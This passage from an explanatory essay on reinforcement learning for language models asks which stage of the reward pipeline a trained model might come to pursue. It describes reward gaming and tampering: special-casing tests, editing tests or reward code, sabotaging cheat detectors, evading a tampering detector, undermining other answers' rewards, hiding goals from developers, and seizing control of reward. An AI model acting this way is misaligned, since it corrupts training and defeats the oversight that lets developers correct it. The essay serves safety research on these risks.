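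Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a way to measure this difference. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled answers, and compared how probable those answers were under the policy with and without the rubric. If the two sets of probabilities move closer during training, the policy is learning to write by default what it would write when given the rubric. With the strong grader, they kept moving closer until the end of training. With the weak grader, they stopped partway through and in some cases moved apart again, even though the grader's scores kept rising. So the policy trained with the weak grader had stopped moving toward its own reading of the rubric but was still moving toward what the grader credited. But a habit of writing what gets credit would produce the same result.

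### Tests and answer checkers

For mathematics and programming, a simple program can often do the grading by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against a set of tests. Baldo and colleagues describe such verifiable rewards as now standard, in part because developers can train on them for much longer before the results get worse.

Grading with tests or an answer key removes the rater, the label and the reward model. It leaves the user's actual preference, the tests or key as a written specification, the checker's output and the stored number. A checker that compares two numbers rarely makes a mistake, so the score reflects the specification much more reliably than it does with a rubric.

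The specification can still be a poor match for what the user wants. A user wants a program that works on all inputs, but the tests try only a few. In mathematics, a solution receives full reward even if it reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out. Lambert describes process reward models, which score each step of a solution, as one way to catch bad reasoning, but they reintroduce a learned network that makes its own errors.

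The remaining candidates can lead to different behavior. A programming model that can see its tests would write general code if it pursued the user's preference. If it pursued the checker's output, it could instead write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected results, or change the test file if it had permission. Frontier models sometimes reason about their graders on such tasks, so they can at least represent this kind of target.

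A model's success does little to distinguish these candidates. Mahmoud and colleagues point to earlier work in which training with verifiable rewards produced substantial gains even when the reward signal was spurious, so better performance after training need not come from learning what the reward was meant to teach.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the raters and their labels but drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the policy that makes the best trade-off between reward and the drift penalty. In the notation of the penalty formula, it is

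π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β × log Z

Z is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Developers can therefore put the policy's own probabilities where the reward model's scores would go, and adjust the policy until it predicts the raters' choices:

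loss = −log σ( β × log(π(B) / π₀(B)) − β × log(π(A) / π₀(A)) )

Here the rater chose B, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Before training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Each update makes B more probable and A less probable, and is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. If 62% of raters prefer B, the difference inside σ should end up at about 0.5. To reach that with β at 0.1, the policy must multiply the odds of B against A by exp(5), or about 150.

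In standard direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from a fixed collection of answer pairs rather than from rewards for answers it writes, and no program stores a reward for an answer. The quantity β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) is called an implicit reward, but it is a poor candidate for something the model could pursue. It rises whenever the model makes an answer more probable, so pursuing it would only mean doing more of whatever the model already does. The remaining candidates are the actual preference, the rater's judgment and the label.

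DPO has no separate reward model, but it still overoptimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this in DPO and two related methods, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Models trained with these methods still make errors when they generalize from a limited set of labels.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the implicit rewards of language models with ordinary reward models built from the same networks and data. The implicit rewards were less accurate when the answers had been paraphrased or translated, but about as accurate or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. An ordinary reward model scores an answer from the network's internal summary of it, which tends to be similar for two wordings of the same thought. An implicit reward depends on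 the probability of the exact words, so raising the reward for one wording can leave the reward for another unchanged or even lower it.

The table shows which candidates each method leaves for a reward-seeker.

| Stage | Classic RLHF | Rubric and language-model grader | Tests or answer key | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written specification | No | The rubric | The tests or key | No |
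| Rater's judgment | Yes, as predicted | No | No | Yes |
| Press or label | Yes, as predicted | No | No | Yes |
| Grader's output | Reward model's score | Grader's score | Pass or fail | No |
| Stored number | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The columns describe pure cases. Annotators in classic RLHF or DPO may follow written guidelines, which adds a specification to those methods too. A chatbot may also be trained with several of these methods in turn, and a habit or target it acquired under one can persist into the next.

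## The stored number and the quantities computed from it

In the summary example, the number in the training computer's memory was 1.1, which is the reward model's score of 1.4 minus a drift penalty of 0.3. The developers intended that subtraction, but the stored number can also differ from the reward model's score unintentionally.

Suppose a programmer gets a sign wrong, so that the program stores −1.4 − 0.3 = −1.7. The reward model still gives B a high score, but training now makes B less likely. A bug could also attach B's score to a different answer, or leave the previous answer's score in place after a test crashes. If the model works as an agent on a computer that can reach the training code, it might change the code or the stored number.

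Training programs usually also log rewards, and developers use the log to draw their charts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers a bug that lets a model overwrite the reward used for the update while the tests still fail and the logged reward stays low. A model that pursued the number used for the update would exploit the bug. Training would then strengthen that behavior, and the charts wouldn't show why. A model that pursued the logged number would tamper with the log instead, which would fool the developers but wouldn't change the weights.

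*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) points out that a reward is usually used both to train the learner and to tell people how well it did the task. A corrupted reward still trains the learner but no longer reliably measures its performance, so people need another way to judge the work.

### Three ways to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. Gaming means exploiting a mistake in the scoring process, as the policy that filled its stories with "galactic" did, while tampering means changing the process itself.

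Their running example is a small grid with one diamond, three rocks and a goal area. At each step, the agent's reward is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so θ_diamond starts at 1 and θ_rock at −1. Each setting has a tile on the grid that flips its sign when the agent steps on it. If the agent brings only the diamond to the goal, it earns 1 per step. If it flips θ_rock and then brings the diamond and all three rocks, it earns 1 + 3 = 4 per step, although by the user's original standard the result is worth 1 − 3 = −2.

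Everitt and Hutter analyze such cases with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's decisions and rewards. An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it has a reason to influence only what lies upstream of its rewards. In the grid, two kinds of path connect a decision to a reward:

- action → objects in the goal area → reward
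- action → reward settings → reward

The user wants the agent to use only the path through the objects. The path through the settings shows that the agent can tamper and has a reason to. A path that reaches the reward only through the agent's own later decisions is less worrying, because all the agent can gain from that part of the world is better information.

The same method identifies three targets for tampering.

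| Target | Path in the diagram | Example | When tampering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | action → reward function → reward | The agent flips the rock setting | The agent can reach the code or settings, and its reward is not already at the maximum |
| Feedback that trains the reward function | action → feedback → reward function → reward | A robot with a feedback button on its head bangs its head against a wall | New feedback changes the reward function while the agent is still collecting rewards |
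| Input to the reward function | action → observation → reward | The agent glues a picture in front of its camera | The reward depends on an observation that is easier to fake than the task is to do |

The conditions matter for language models. In classic RLHF, misleading a rater can raise a model's reward only after the developers refit the reward model, so a model that cares only about its current episode would have no reason to do it. Tampering with inputs can raise reward without that delay, as when Cohen's card is placed in front of the lens or an assistant edits an installation log before a grader reads it.

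Everitt and Hutter treat changing the stored number as a form of reward function tampering. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI system administrator inspecting a suspicious process notices a variable in memory that almost perfectly tracks its reward. It discovers that changing the variable raises its reward far beyond the normal range, and starts encrypting the system so that nobody can lower the value. Unlike a chatbot with fixed weights, this administrator keeps learning after release and can observe its reward.

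### Judging plans by the current reward function

Developers could try to keep the agent away from its reward function, but Everitt and Hutter expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defenses. They propose changing how the agent evaluates its plans. An ordinary planner predicts how each plan will change the world, including the reward function, and adds up the rewards it would then receive. Their alternative makes the same predictions about the world but scores them with the reward function in force at the time of planning:

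Ordinary planner: Σₖ R(Sₖ; Θₖ)

Current-reward-function planner: Σₖ R(Sₖ; Θₜ)

Here Sₖ is the predicted state of the world at a future step k, Θₖ is the reward function at that step, and Θₜ is the reward function now. In the grid, the ordinary planner values the plan to flip the rock setting at 4 per step once everything is in place. The other planner values it at −2 because its current settings penalize rocks. Both value the plan to bring only the diamond at 1, so only the ordinary planner tampers.

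The method requires that the agent can evaluate the reward function for situations it hasn't reached. An agent that learns to predict rewards from experience lacks the same protection. If it steps on the rock tile by accident and later earns reward for rocks, it will learn that flipping the setting leads to more reward. Byrnes's button-seeking learner would be in the same position after shorting the wire once.

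In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea in a similar grid, where the agent could push a word to change which objects earned reward. An ordinary learner pushed the word and collected rocks, which were more plentiful than diamonds. The alternative learner kept separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds it could deliver, and maximized whichever the current rule rewarded. It earned less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds.

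A planner of this kind still has to account for possible later changes to its reward function. If it expects its future decisions to follow the new function, it has a reason to protect the current one, even from the user. Everitt and Hutter describe a version of the grid in which an expert who gives correct feedback and a fool who approves of everything both chase the agent. At first the agent runs from both.

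If the agent plans as if its reward function will never change, it doesn't resist correction, but it doesn't guard against accidents either. It would walk across the tiles if they lay on the shortest route. It might also start a diamond-making machine that nobody can stop, even if it could predict that the user will want only a million diamonds.

Neither version solves the problem of faked inputs. If the current reward function scores a camera image, a picture glued in front of the camera still gets a high score.

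A more ambitious design makes the user's actual preference the agent's goal and treats feedback only as evidence about that preference. The agent never sees its true reward. If it knows that the fool approves of everything, it learns nothing from the fool's approval, because that approval is equally likely whatever the user wants. It also can't plan to shift its beliefs in a convenient direction, because by Bayes' rule the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief. But the designers must specify how feedback depends on the preference in every situation, including those where someone has tampered with the feedback. The agent can't learn this relationship from data, because the data never contain the preference.

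Standard RLHF uses none of these designs. PPO strengthens whatever preceded a higher stored number than expected, regardless of how the number got there.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a remedy closer to ordinary training. At each step, the policy independently samples two actions. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor judges how good the other would have been. The update changes only the probability of the action the supervisor judged.

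Suppose the agent can work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next rating. The policy currently chooses each action half the time. In ordinary training, working brings a rating of 1 and tampering brings 0 + 10 = 10, so tampering becomes more likely. With separate samples, the agent tampers half the time whichever action the supervisor is judging, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. Training then favors work, because working averages 6 and tampering 5, the same difference of 1 as if tampering didn't change the ratings.

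The calculation depends on tampering adding the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this often won't hold. An agent might take an action that raises only that action's ratings, which would make the tampering look good. The method also wouldn't stop a chatbot from writing persuasive falsehoods, because the answer being rated is the one that misleads the rater.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The program stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, and moving the other corrupts all later ones. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

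| Feedback used in training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately sampled action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The approval results come from a policy-gradient method. With Q-learning, another common training method, sampling the actions separately reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

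Much of the improvement came from the switch to approval. The approval agents maximized only the next rating, so they had no reason to look for blocks, though they tampered with blocks they met on their way to the apples. The supervisor was also unusually good because it was a network already trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions without seeing their results.

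The tampering detector caught all tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that had trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Tampering by language models

The easiest way to let a language model control its reward is to have it grade itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) did this and found that rewards rose to nearly the maximum while accuracy stayed low. When the models graded themselves after the same prompts but the grades didn't affect their rewards, the rewards continued to track accuracy, so self-grading alone did not explain the inflation. According to the paper, such behavior is favored when the model can influence how its reward is measured, keeps that influence over many rounds, and finds that manipulation consistently brings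 more reward than honest work. A habit of giving high grades would be enough to produce the result, since training directly strengthened that habit.

Tampering with reward code looks more deliberate. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment at Anthropic, Denison and colleagues found that a model that had learned to game easier tasks went on to rewrite its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those, it also altered tests that might have exposed the change. A model without this training never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

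MacDiarmid and colleagues followed this up in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). In 12% of trials, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks sabotaged code meant to detect such cheating. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that sabotage of oversight became more common in OpenAI's o3-mini as the model learned to reward hack, and less common in a baseline model that didn't learn to.

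The 0.14% rate is for rewriting reward code and the 12% rate is for sabotaging a detector, so comparing them doesn't show whether reward tampering became more common. Neither rate identifies the model's goal. A model might rewrite reward code to raise the stored number, or because it generally exploits whatever a task leaves open. Sabotaging a detector may not raise the current reward at all. A model might do it to avoid correction, or as part of a broader shift toward bad behavior.

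### From the number to the released model

Cohen's learner keeps a tally of the rewards it observes, so the stored number is the last quantity in the chain. But when a network is trained by weight updates, the training program computes further quantities from that number before changing the weights.

One of these is the return. In basic reinforcement learning, it adds up the reward that follows an action and all later rewards in the episode, usually giving less weight to those further away:

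Gₜ = rₜ + γ × rₜ₊₁ + γ² × rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward after action t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a programming agent takes three actions and receives rewards of 0.2, 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the third action has a return of 1 and the second has a return of 0.9. The first has a return of 0.2 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.01, most of which comes from the reward for the third action.

The program then compares the return with what it expected. In the simplest version, the advantage is

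Aₜ = Gₜ − V(sₜ)

where V(sₜ) is an estimate of the return from the situation sₜ before the action. If the estimate for the first action was 1.2, its advantage is 1.01 − 1.2 = −0.19. Training makes the action less likely even though every reward was zero or higher.

The basic weight update is

θ ← θ + α × Σₜ Aₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The symbol θ now stands for the policy's weights, and α sets the size of the update. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes action aₜ more likely in situation sₜ. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. PPO adds a limit called clipping, which typically removes the push for further change once an action's probability has moved by about 20%.

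After an update, developers run many more, test several versions of the model, and release one. A way of thinking that earned high reward may still disappear if the developers notice it and train it away, or if they discard the version that has it. Its survival ultimately depends on its influence on the model that people use.

### Reward, return and influence

Redwood Research uses the term fitness-seeker for a model that pursues success in this process, whether as reward or as something close to it. Three of the possible goals correspond to different points along the chain:

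- A seeker of reward on the episode is the classic reward-seeker.
- A seeker of return on the action wants the return for its current action to be high, whatever happens to the other actions.
- A seeker of deployment influence wants its current way of thinking to shape what the released model does, even at the cost of some reward.

Models that pursue reward, return or influence often act alike. When a chatbot's answer gets a single reward at the end, without discounting, the return for every action in the answer equals that reward, so a model that pursues return makes the same choices as one that pursues reward. If high reward also makes a way of thinking more likely to survive until release, a model that pursues influence makes those choices too.

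Several rewards in one episode needn't cause conflict, because with ordinary discounting each action still gets credit for helping the next one do well. Conflict arises when developers judge different actions by different standards.

Suppose an agent writes a plan and then a program. Developers reinforce the plan only for a supervisor's approval, and the program only for passing tests at the end. Plan X gets 0.8 for approval but leads to a test score of 0.5. Plan Y gets 0.3 for approval but leads to a test score of 1. An agent that pursued the final reward would choose Y, while one that pursued the return on its planning step would choose X. The update strengthens X because the return for the planning step contains only the approval.

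In causal graph terms, return screens off reward, meaning that once we know an action's return, knowing the reward doesn't further help us predict how training will change that action. As with the earlier stages, training depends on the later quantity, so when reward and return differ, it favors models that pursue return.

Some training methods compute an answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of several answers to the same prompt from its own reward. If four answers each receive a reward of 0.8, each has an advantage of 0. If one answer could reduce the other three rewards to 0, the average would fall to 0.2 and its own advantage would rise to 0.6, though its reward hadn't changed. Redwood Research points out that training would favor such sabotage if a model discovered it.

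With clipping, an action can have a higher expected return than another and still be reinforced less. An action with an advantage of 100 one time in a hundred and −0.4 otherwise has an average advantage of 1 − 0.396 = 0.604, which is better than a reliable 0.5. But if every update is large enough to reach the 20% limit, the rare success strengthens the action no more than each small failure weakens it. A model that maximized expected return would take the gamble, and training would tend to remove that tendency. Redwood Research notes that this could favor influence-seeking, but it could also produce a model that still seeks high return and gives less weight to very large values.

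### How the risks differ

A model that seeks reward on the episode is probably the easiest of the three to notice. Its goal doesn't extend past the episode, so it may take an obvious chance to raise its reward even if developers then retrain it. Researchers can test for this by giving a model such a chance. The model might also make a good monitor for other copies of itself, because it would get reward for reporting their misbehavior and nothing for letting them succeed. This stops working if the other copies can persuade it not to report them, or if their attacks become so subtle that it doesn't expect developers to reward a report.

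How much harm this model could do depends on what it counts as an episode. It could hardly seize lasting control while writing a short answer. If it counts months of work after release as one episode, it has much more time to secure its reward and a much stronger reason to do so.

A model that seeks only the return on its current action might be safer, since a single action is unlikely to be enough for a takeover and the model has no common goal across actions. Redwood Research has limited trust in this argument because a model that gained control of the reward system through some actions could easily reward others for helping, so even a slight inclination to cooperate across actions might be enough. It also considers this kind of goal less plausible when each action is a single token, which leaves the model little computation for pursuing a separate goal at each action.

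Redwood Research worries most about the seeker of deployment influence. This model would turn down an easy reward if taking it might lead developers to replace the model. It resembles a schemer, a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some further goal later, but an influence-seeker wants the influence itself, usually over a shorter period. Developers might create one by accident. If they keep training away models that openly grab reward, they may be left with models that hide what they want. A powerful enough model could also take control so that nobody could ever replace it.

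In its follow-up on risks and remedies, Redwood Research argues that fitness-seekers in general are easier to manage than schemers, because developers could often give them what they want without giving up much. But an outsider could also offer them what they want. They might also do careful work only where somebody can check it, which would be a serious problem if developers relied on them for safety research. Their goals might also change, since one copy could adopt a more ambitious goal during a long task and pass it on to others through shared memory.

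These arguments concern idealized models, and Redwood Research expects real ones to have mixed motives. One mixture it mentions combines the two ends of the chain. A model might see itself as a helpful assistant that does what the user wants, but have learned in training that the user wants whatever gets rewarded. It would act much like a reward-seeker, but might behave better if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else.

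## What decides which stage a learner pursues

The choice between stages matters only if a model pursues reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning gives no general reason to expect this. The essay is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, where reward affects the model only through weight updates. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

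### What an update strengthens

In Turner's example of the trash-collecting robot, the trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in the bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations that led to the action, and those computations were about the trash and the bin. Thoughts about the button played no part, so the update doesn't strengthen them. If the robot later works out that pressing the button would trigger an update, that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press it.

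The update would also strengthen the thought "putting this away will bring reward" if the robot happened to have it, but anyone who expects that thought has to explain why an untrained network would have it. Turner illustrates the problem with a room that has a blue wall. The robot might just as well think that putting trash away will make the wall blue. The wall is always blue afterward, so the same argument would predict a robot obsessed with blue walls.

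Training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for high reward itself. This weakens another common argument, that agents should want reward because training selects for it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects as much as it favors getting reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people have that as their main aim. Turner adds many hypotheses to the five stages in the earlier likelihood calculation, because trash in the bin fits the past rewards as well as a number in memory does.

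Part of the dispute is about words. Turner reports an argument with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who had given a talk on the subject. A commenter suggested that Bengio meant only that training searches for a policy with high reward, while Turner was denying that the policy must have reward as its goal. Turner remembered Bengio making a stronger claim, that trained policies would keep maximizing reward in new situations.

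Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agreed that a definition can't settle the matter and complained that "maximizing reward" is ambiguous. Järviniemi later added that some forms of reward-seeking are very likely and don't contradict the essay.

### Learners that plan and models that know

Turner's argument doesn't cover every learner. A program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward does pursue reward, because its designers made reward the criterion of the search. Cohen's experimenting learner works this way.

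Policy-gradient training can also produce a network that behaves like such a planner, although the training algorithm itself contains no planning. Suppose a game has two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarding lever changes from time to time. A network that receives no record of past rewards can learn only a fixed preference. If the input includes that record, training favors switching levers after a run of failures. When the developers freeze the weights and change the rewarding lever again, this network still finds it within a few pulls.

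This requires the reward to be part of the model's input, which it never is in standard RLHF. A language model working as an agent does receive related signals, such as a failed test or an annoyed reply from the user. The lever example therefore gives more reason to expect a model to pursue visible signs of success than to pursue the stored number.

Language models also differ from the trash robot in having read about reinforcement learning before their own begins. A thought like "the grader will want a table here" can therefore occur early, and an update can strengthen it if a high score follows. Turner has since accepted that RLHF may reinforce such thoughts and regards the rest as an empirical question.

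*Without specific countermeasures*, a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra on Cold Takes, imagines a future model called Alex that can do scientific research by itself. Cotra expects that being a model in training would be as obvious to Alex as the fact that dropped objects fall. Alex would be like a college student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading and uses that knowledge when it helps.

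One commenter on Turner's follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, takes a position between the two. The commenter thinks recent models want to solve "the task", but in a sense closer to reward than to what people intended, since tampering with the test code counts as solving it. The commenter also doubts that OpenAI's o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, and thinks its drive to solve the task is limited to certain kinds of coding. On this view, the model's target is something like passing the tests, which is in the middle of the chain.

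### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris treat reward-seeking and Turner's learned habits as possible results of the same process. Their basic unit is the cognitive pattern, any computation inside a model that affects its actions, such as a reflex or a goal. A pattern has influence to the extent that the model would act differently without it, and it gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it.

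They draw the process as a causal graph. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. In simplified form:

actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

One can judge how well a motive would do by finding its target on the graph and checking whether pursuing that target increases the motive's influence in deployment, the period when people use the model for real work.

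Suppose there are ten tests, one of which demands a wrong answer, and a flattering comment in the code raises the reward model's score from 0.5 to 0.8. (The numbers are invented.) An agent that wants only correct code passes nine tests and earns 9.5. An agent that wants reward adds a special case for the faulty test and a flattering comment, and earns 10.8. Two other kinds of agent can also earn 10.8:

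- A schemer needs influence to reach its long-term goal, and it needs reward to keep its influence.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower motives, such as passing every test and pleasing the reader, in proportions that happen to bring the highest reward. Some of them may be plain habits.

All three kinds are equally fit, meaning that their behavior is equally likely to be selected. Turner's trash robot would be a kludge. The motive the developers wanted is less fit whenever a flaw in the scoring rewards some other behavior more.

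Training can also strengthen a motive whose target doesn't cause selection. For example, an agent might aim for a high number in the reward log. If it can't edit the log, its best option is to pass the tests, which also raises the reward used for the update, so training strengthens the motive. Once the agent can edit the log directly, it no longer needs to pass the tests, and the motive loses this advantage. Similarly, classic RLHF can strengthen a motive to impress the rater, since whatever would impress a rater usually raises the reward model's score too.

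Fitness only partly decides the outcome, because training never reaches the best possible behavior. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that many current models probably finish training without some hacks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. They compare their method to Bayesian inference, with selection as the evidence. The prior is everything else that makes training more likely to arrive at one motive than another, and it decides between equally fit motives.

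### How often the stages disagree

Conflicts between a model's goal and its reward favor the later stages. Kokotajlo (2025) gives the usual argument in *AI Goals Forecast*. If a capable model aims at anything other than reinforcement, it will score lower than it could in some training situations, and each of these pushes it toward aiming at reinforcement. Cotra adds that a completely honest model can at best score as well as one that pursues reward, and only if training contains no situation in which the model could see that dishonesty would score higher.

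The strength of this push depends on how many such situations the model encounters in training. They may be rare, and training lasts a limited number of steps. A model might also learn early that it gets caught when it tries a certain trick, and then never try the subtler version that would have worked, in which case the trick adds nothing to the push.

Some pairs of stages differ more often than others. Polished falsehoods fool raters fairly regularly, and reward models often mispredict raters. The reward model's output and the number stored in memory rarely differ, except through routine adjustments such as the drift penalty. So conflicts between stages can push a model away from pursuing the user's preference and the rater's judgment, but in most pipelines they do little to move it from pursuing the reward model's output to pursuing the stored number.

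When the causal graph includes the developers' checks before release, a plain reward-seeker is no longer among the fittest learners. The checks can favor a learner that pursues the user's preference, but also the seeker of deployment influence described earlier.

### Simplicity and the cost of reasoning

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) suspects that a goal's simplicity has only a small effect on whether training produces it, though people often argue that training favors simple goals. A capable model must represent its task and the scoring process whatever its goal is, so making one of these concepts its goal may require little more than pointing to it. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to single out any one of them, which at one bit per parameter takes 50 parameters out of a trillion. On this estimate, a difference in simplicity between "what the user wants" and "what the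 reward model outputs" could hardly matter.

Generality may matter more, because a single motive that works everywhere takes up less of the network than a separate motive for every kind of task. When developers mix reward models, rubrics and tests, "whatever scores this answer" covers all of them, while "what the rater thinks" covers only some. This favors the grader's output, understood broadly, or the stored number. But "what the user wants" is just as general, so the argument is stronger against kludges than against the user's preference.

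It is hard to predict which goal will be simplest for a network to learn. Kokotajlo describes a small network that researchers trained to find cheese in mazes, where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it toward the corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner had earned the same reward in training, and the corner turned out to be easier to learn. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay on Alex, Cotra asks optimists for successful predictions of such quirks, such as that a model rewarded for approaching red objects will approach purple ones instead. Cotra would take seriously the claim that training naturally favors honest goals if optimists made many correct predictions of this kind.

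A schemer's reasoning also takes computation. Carlsmith supposes that a network can take at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and that a schemer uses ten of them, or 0.1%, to work out that it should do well in training. He also roughly estimates that representing a complex concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the network's parameters, or 0.0001%. The share of steps used for the reasoning is therefore about a thousand times the share of parameters that a simpler goal could save, though Carlsmith stresses that this is a toy calculation.

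The stages also differ in how much computation they require. A model that pursues the user's preference has to work out what the user needs. One that pursues the rater's judgment also has to work out what the rater will miss, and one that pursues the reward model's output has to predict the errors of a particular network. This difference favors habits first and the user's preference second, because they require the least computation. The advantage is smaller for a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, unless the developers penalize length.

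### What the model has read and what it can see

Pretraining gives a model many descriptions of people helping one another and of what people want, which makes the user's preference an easy goal to pick up. But the pretraining text also describes AI systems that cheat for reward. Kokotajlo cites a preliminary experiment by Anthropic in which training on documents about reward hacking made a model more likely to hack rewards. Pretraining may therefore favor the two ends of the chain, the user's preference and the reward, over the stages between them, since stories about AI mention helpfulness and reward far more often than a rater's interface.

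During training, the model always sees the user's request, and a coding agent can often read the tests. The model doesn't see the reward model's score or the stored number. A goal that the model can connect to its observations should be easier to learn, so the model is less likely to pursue those last two stages. But a model can infer a great deal about something it never sees, and the score affects every update.

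Kokotajlo uses a related idea to compare the developers' intentions with a written specification, such as a list of rules for the model. The specification is "closer to the action" because a grader may read it while scoring each attempt, whereas nobody consults the developers' intentions then. It is also more definite than the intentions of hundreds of employees, who may disagree. This gives some reason to expect a model to follow the text where it conflicts with what its writers meant. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the same reasoning favors what actually gets reinforced over the text, because what gets reinforced is more definite still.

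### Kokotajlo's six hypotheses

These considerations support different conclusions, and people who know them well weigh them very differently. Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in Agent-3, a fictional model from their *AI 2027* scenario. Agent-3 automates AI research, and other AI systems do almost all of its grading. Each person's probabilities can add up to more than 100% because several goals can be prominent at once.

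| Goal | Nearest stage | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | Actual preference | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | None exactly | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | Grader's output or stored number | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and generally useful goals | None | 50% | 80% | 50% |
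| Something else | None | 50% | 90% | 50% |

An unintended version might be a rule of honesty that the model interprets loosely because doing so scores better. A proxy is something that correlated with reward in training. For example, if Agent-3 had trained on thousands of video games, a score counter in its office chat program might distract it from its work. "Something else" includes roles from science fiction and conclusions from the model's own moral reasoning.

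In April 2025, Kokotajlo put the chance that reinforcement would feature at 50%, ten times Larsen's estimate for the same imagined model. These estimates are best read as a record of expert disagreement. They also don't separate the grader's output from the stored number, so even Kokotajlo's higher estimate doesn't indicate which of the two the model would pursue.

Kokotajlo draws another distinction within this hypothesis, between a model whose goal is to get reinforced and one whose goal is to do what would be reinforced if training were still going on. Suppose each writes a summary after the developers have stopped updating its weights. The first has no reason to polish its summary unless it suspects that it is still in training, while the second polishes its summary anyway. If both could edit the scoring program, the first would have a reason to do so. The second would have little reason,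 because editing the program doesn't change what the original program would have rewarded.

### Which part of the process counts

Carlsmith describes a reward process much like the later part of the chain. Its parts match closely in training, so Carlsmith groups them as "reward on the episode". But models that value different parts might behave very differently in new situations. One might falsify the data about its behavior, another might manipulate the evaluator, and a third might alter the numbers in a database. Carlsmith doesn't predict which to expect and calls for experiments.

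In a footnote, Carlsmith divides the possibilities further. A model might care about the scoring process used when it was trained, or about whatever process is in use now. He considers the latter more likely if training continues, because a model still aiming at the old standard would lose reward under the new one. A model might also care about a physical process or about a hypothetical one, such as what certain evaluators would think. Caring about a physical process gives the model a clear incentive to interfere with it, but it is much less clear what caring about a hypothetical one would lead the model to do.

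The stage a model pursues also depends on whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means. A model that wants reward only to keep its goals from changing should care about the end of the chain, because that is what determines the weight update. If a model values reward for its own sake, the stage it pursues depends on how training shaped it.

Cotra considers three things Alex might pursue as reward: the number recorded in a data center, people entering a high score, or people believing that it did well. If Alex became powerful enough, it could seize the data center, force people to enter high scores, or show them false records of its work. Cotra concludes that under most interpretations of "reward", Alex would then try to take control. For a model that powerful, it would matter less which late stage it pursued.

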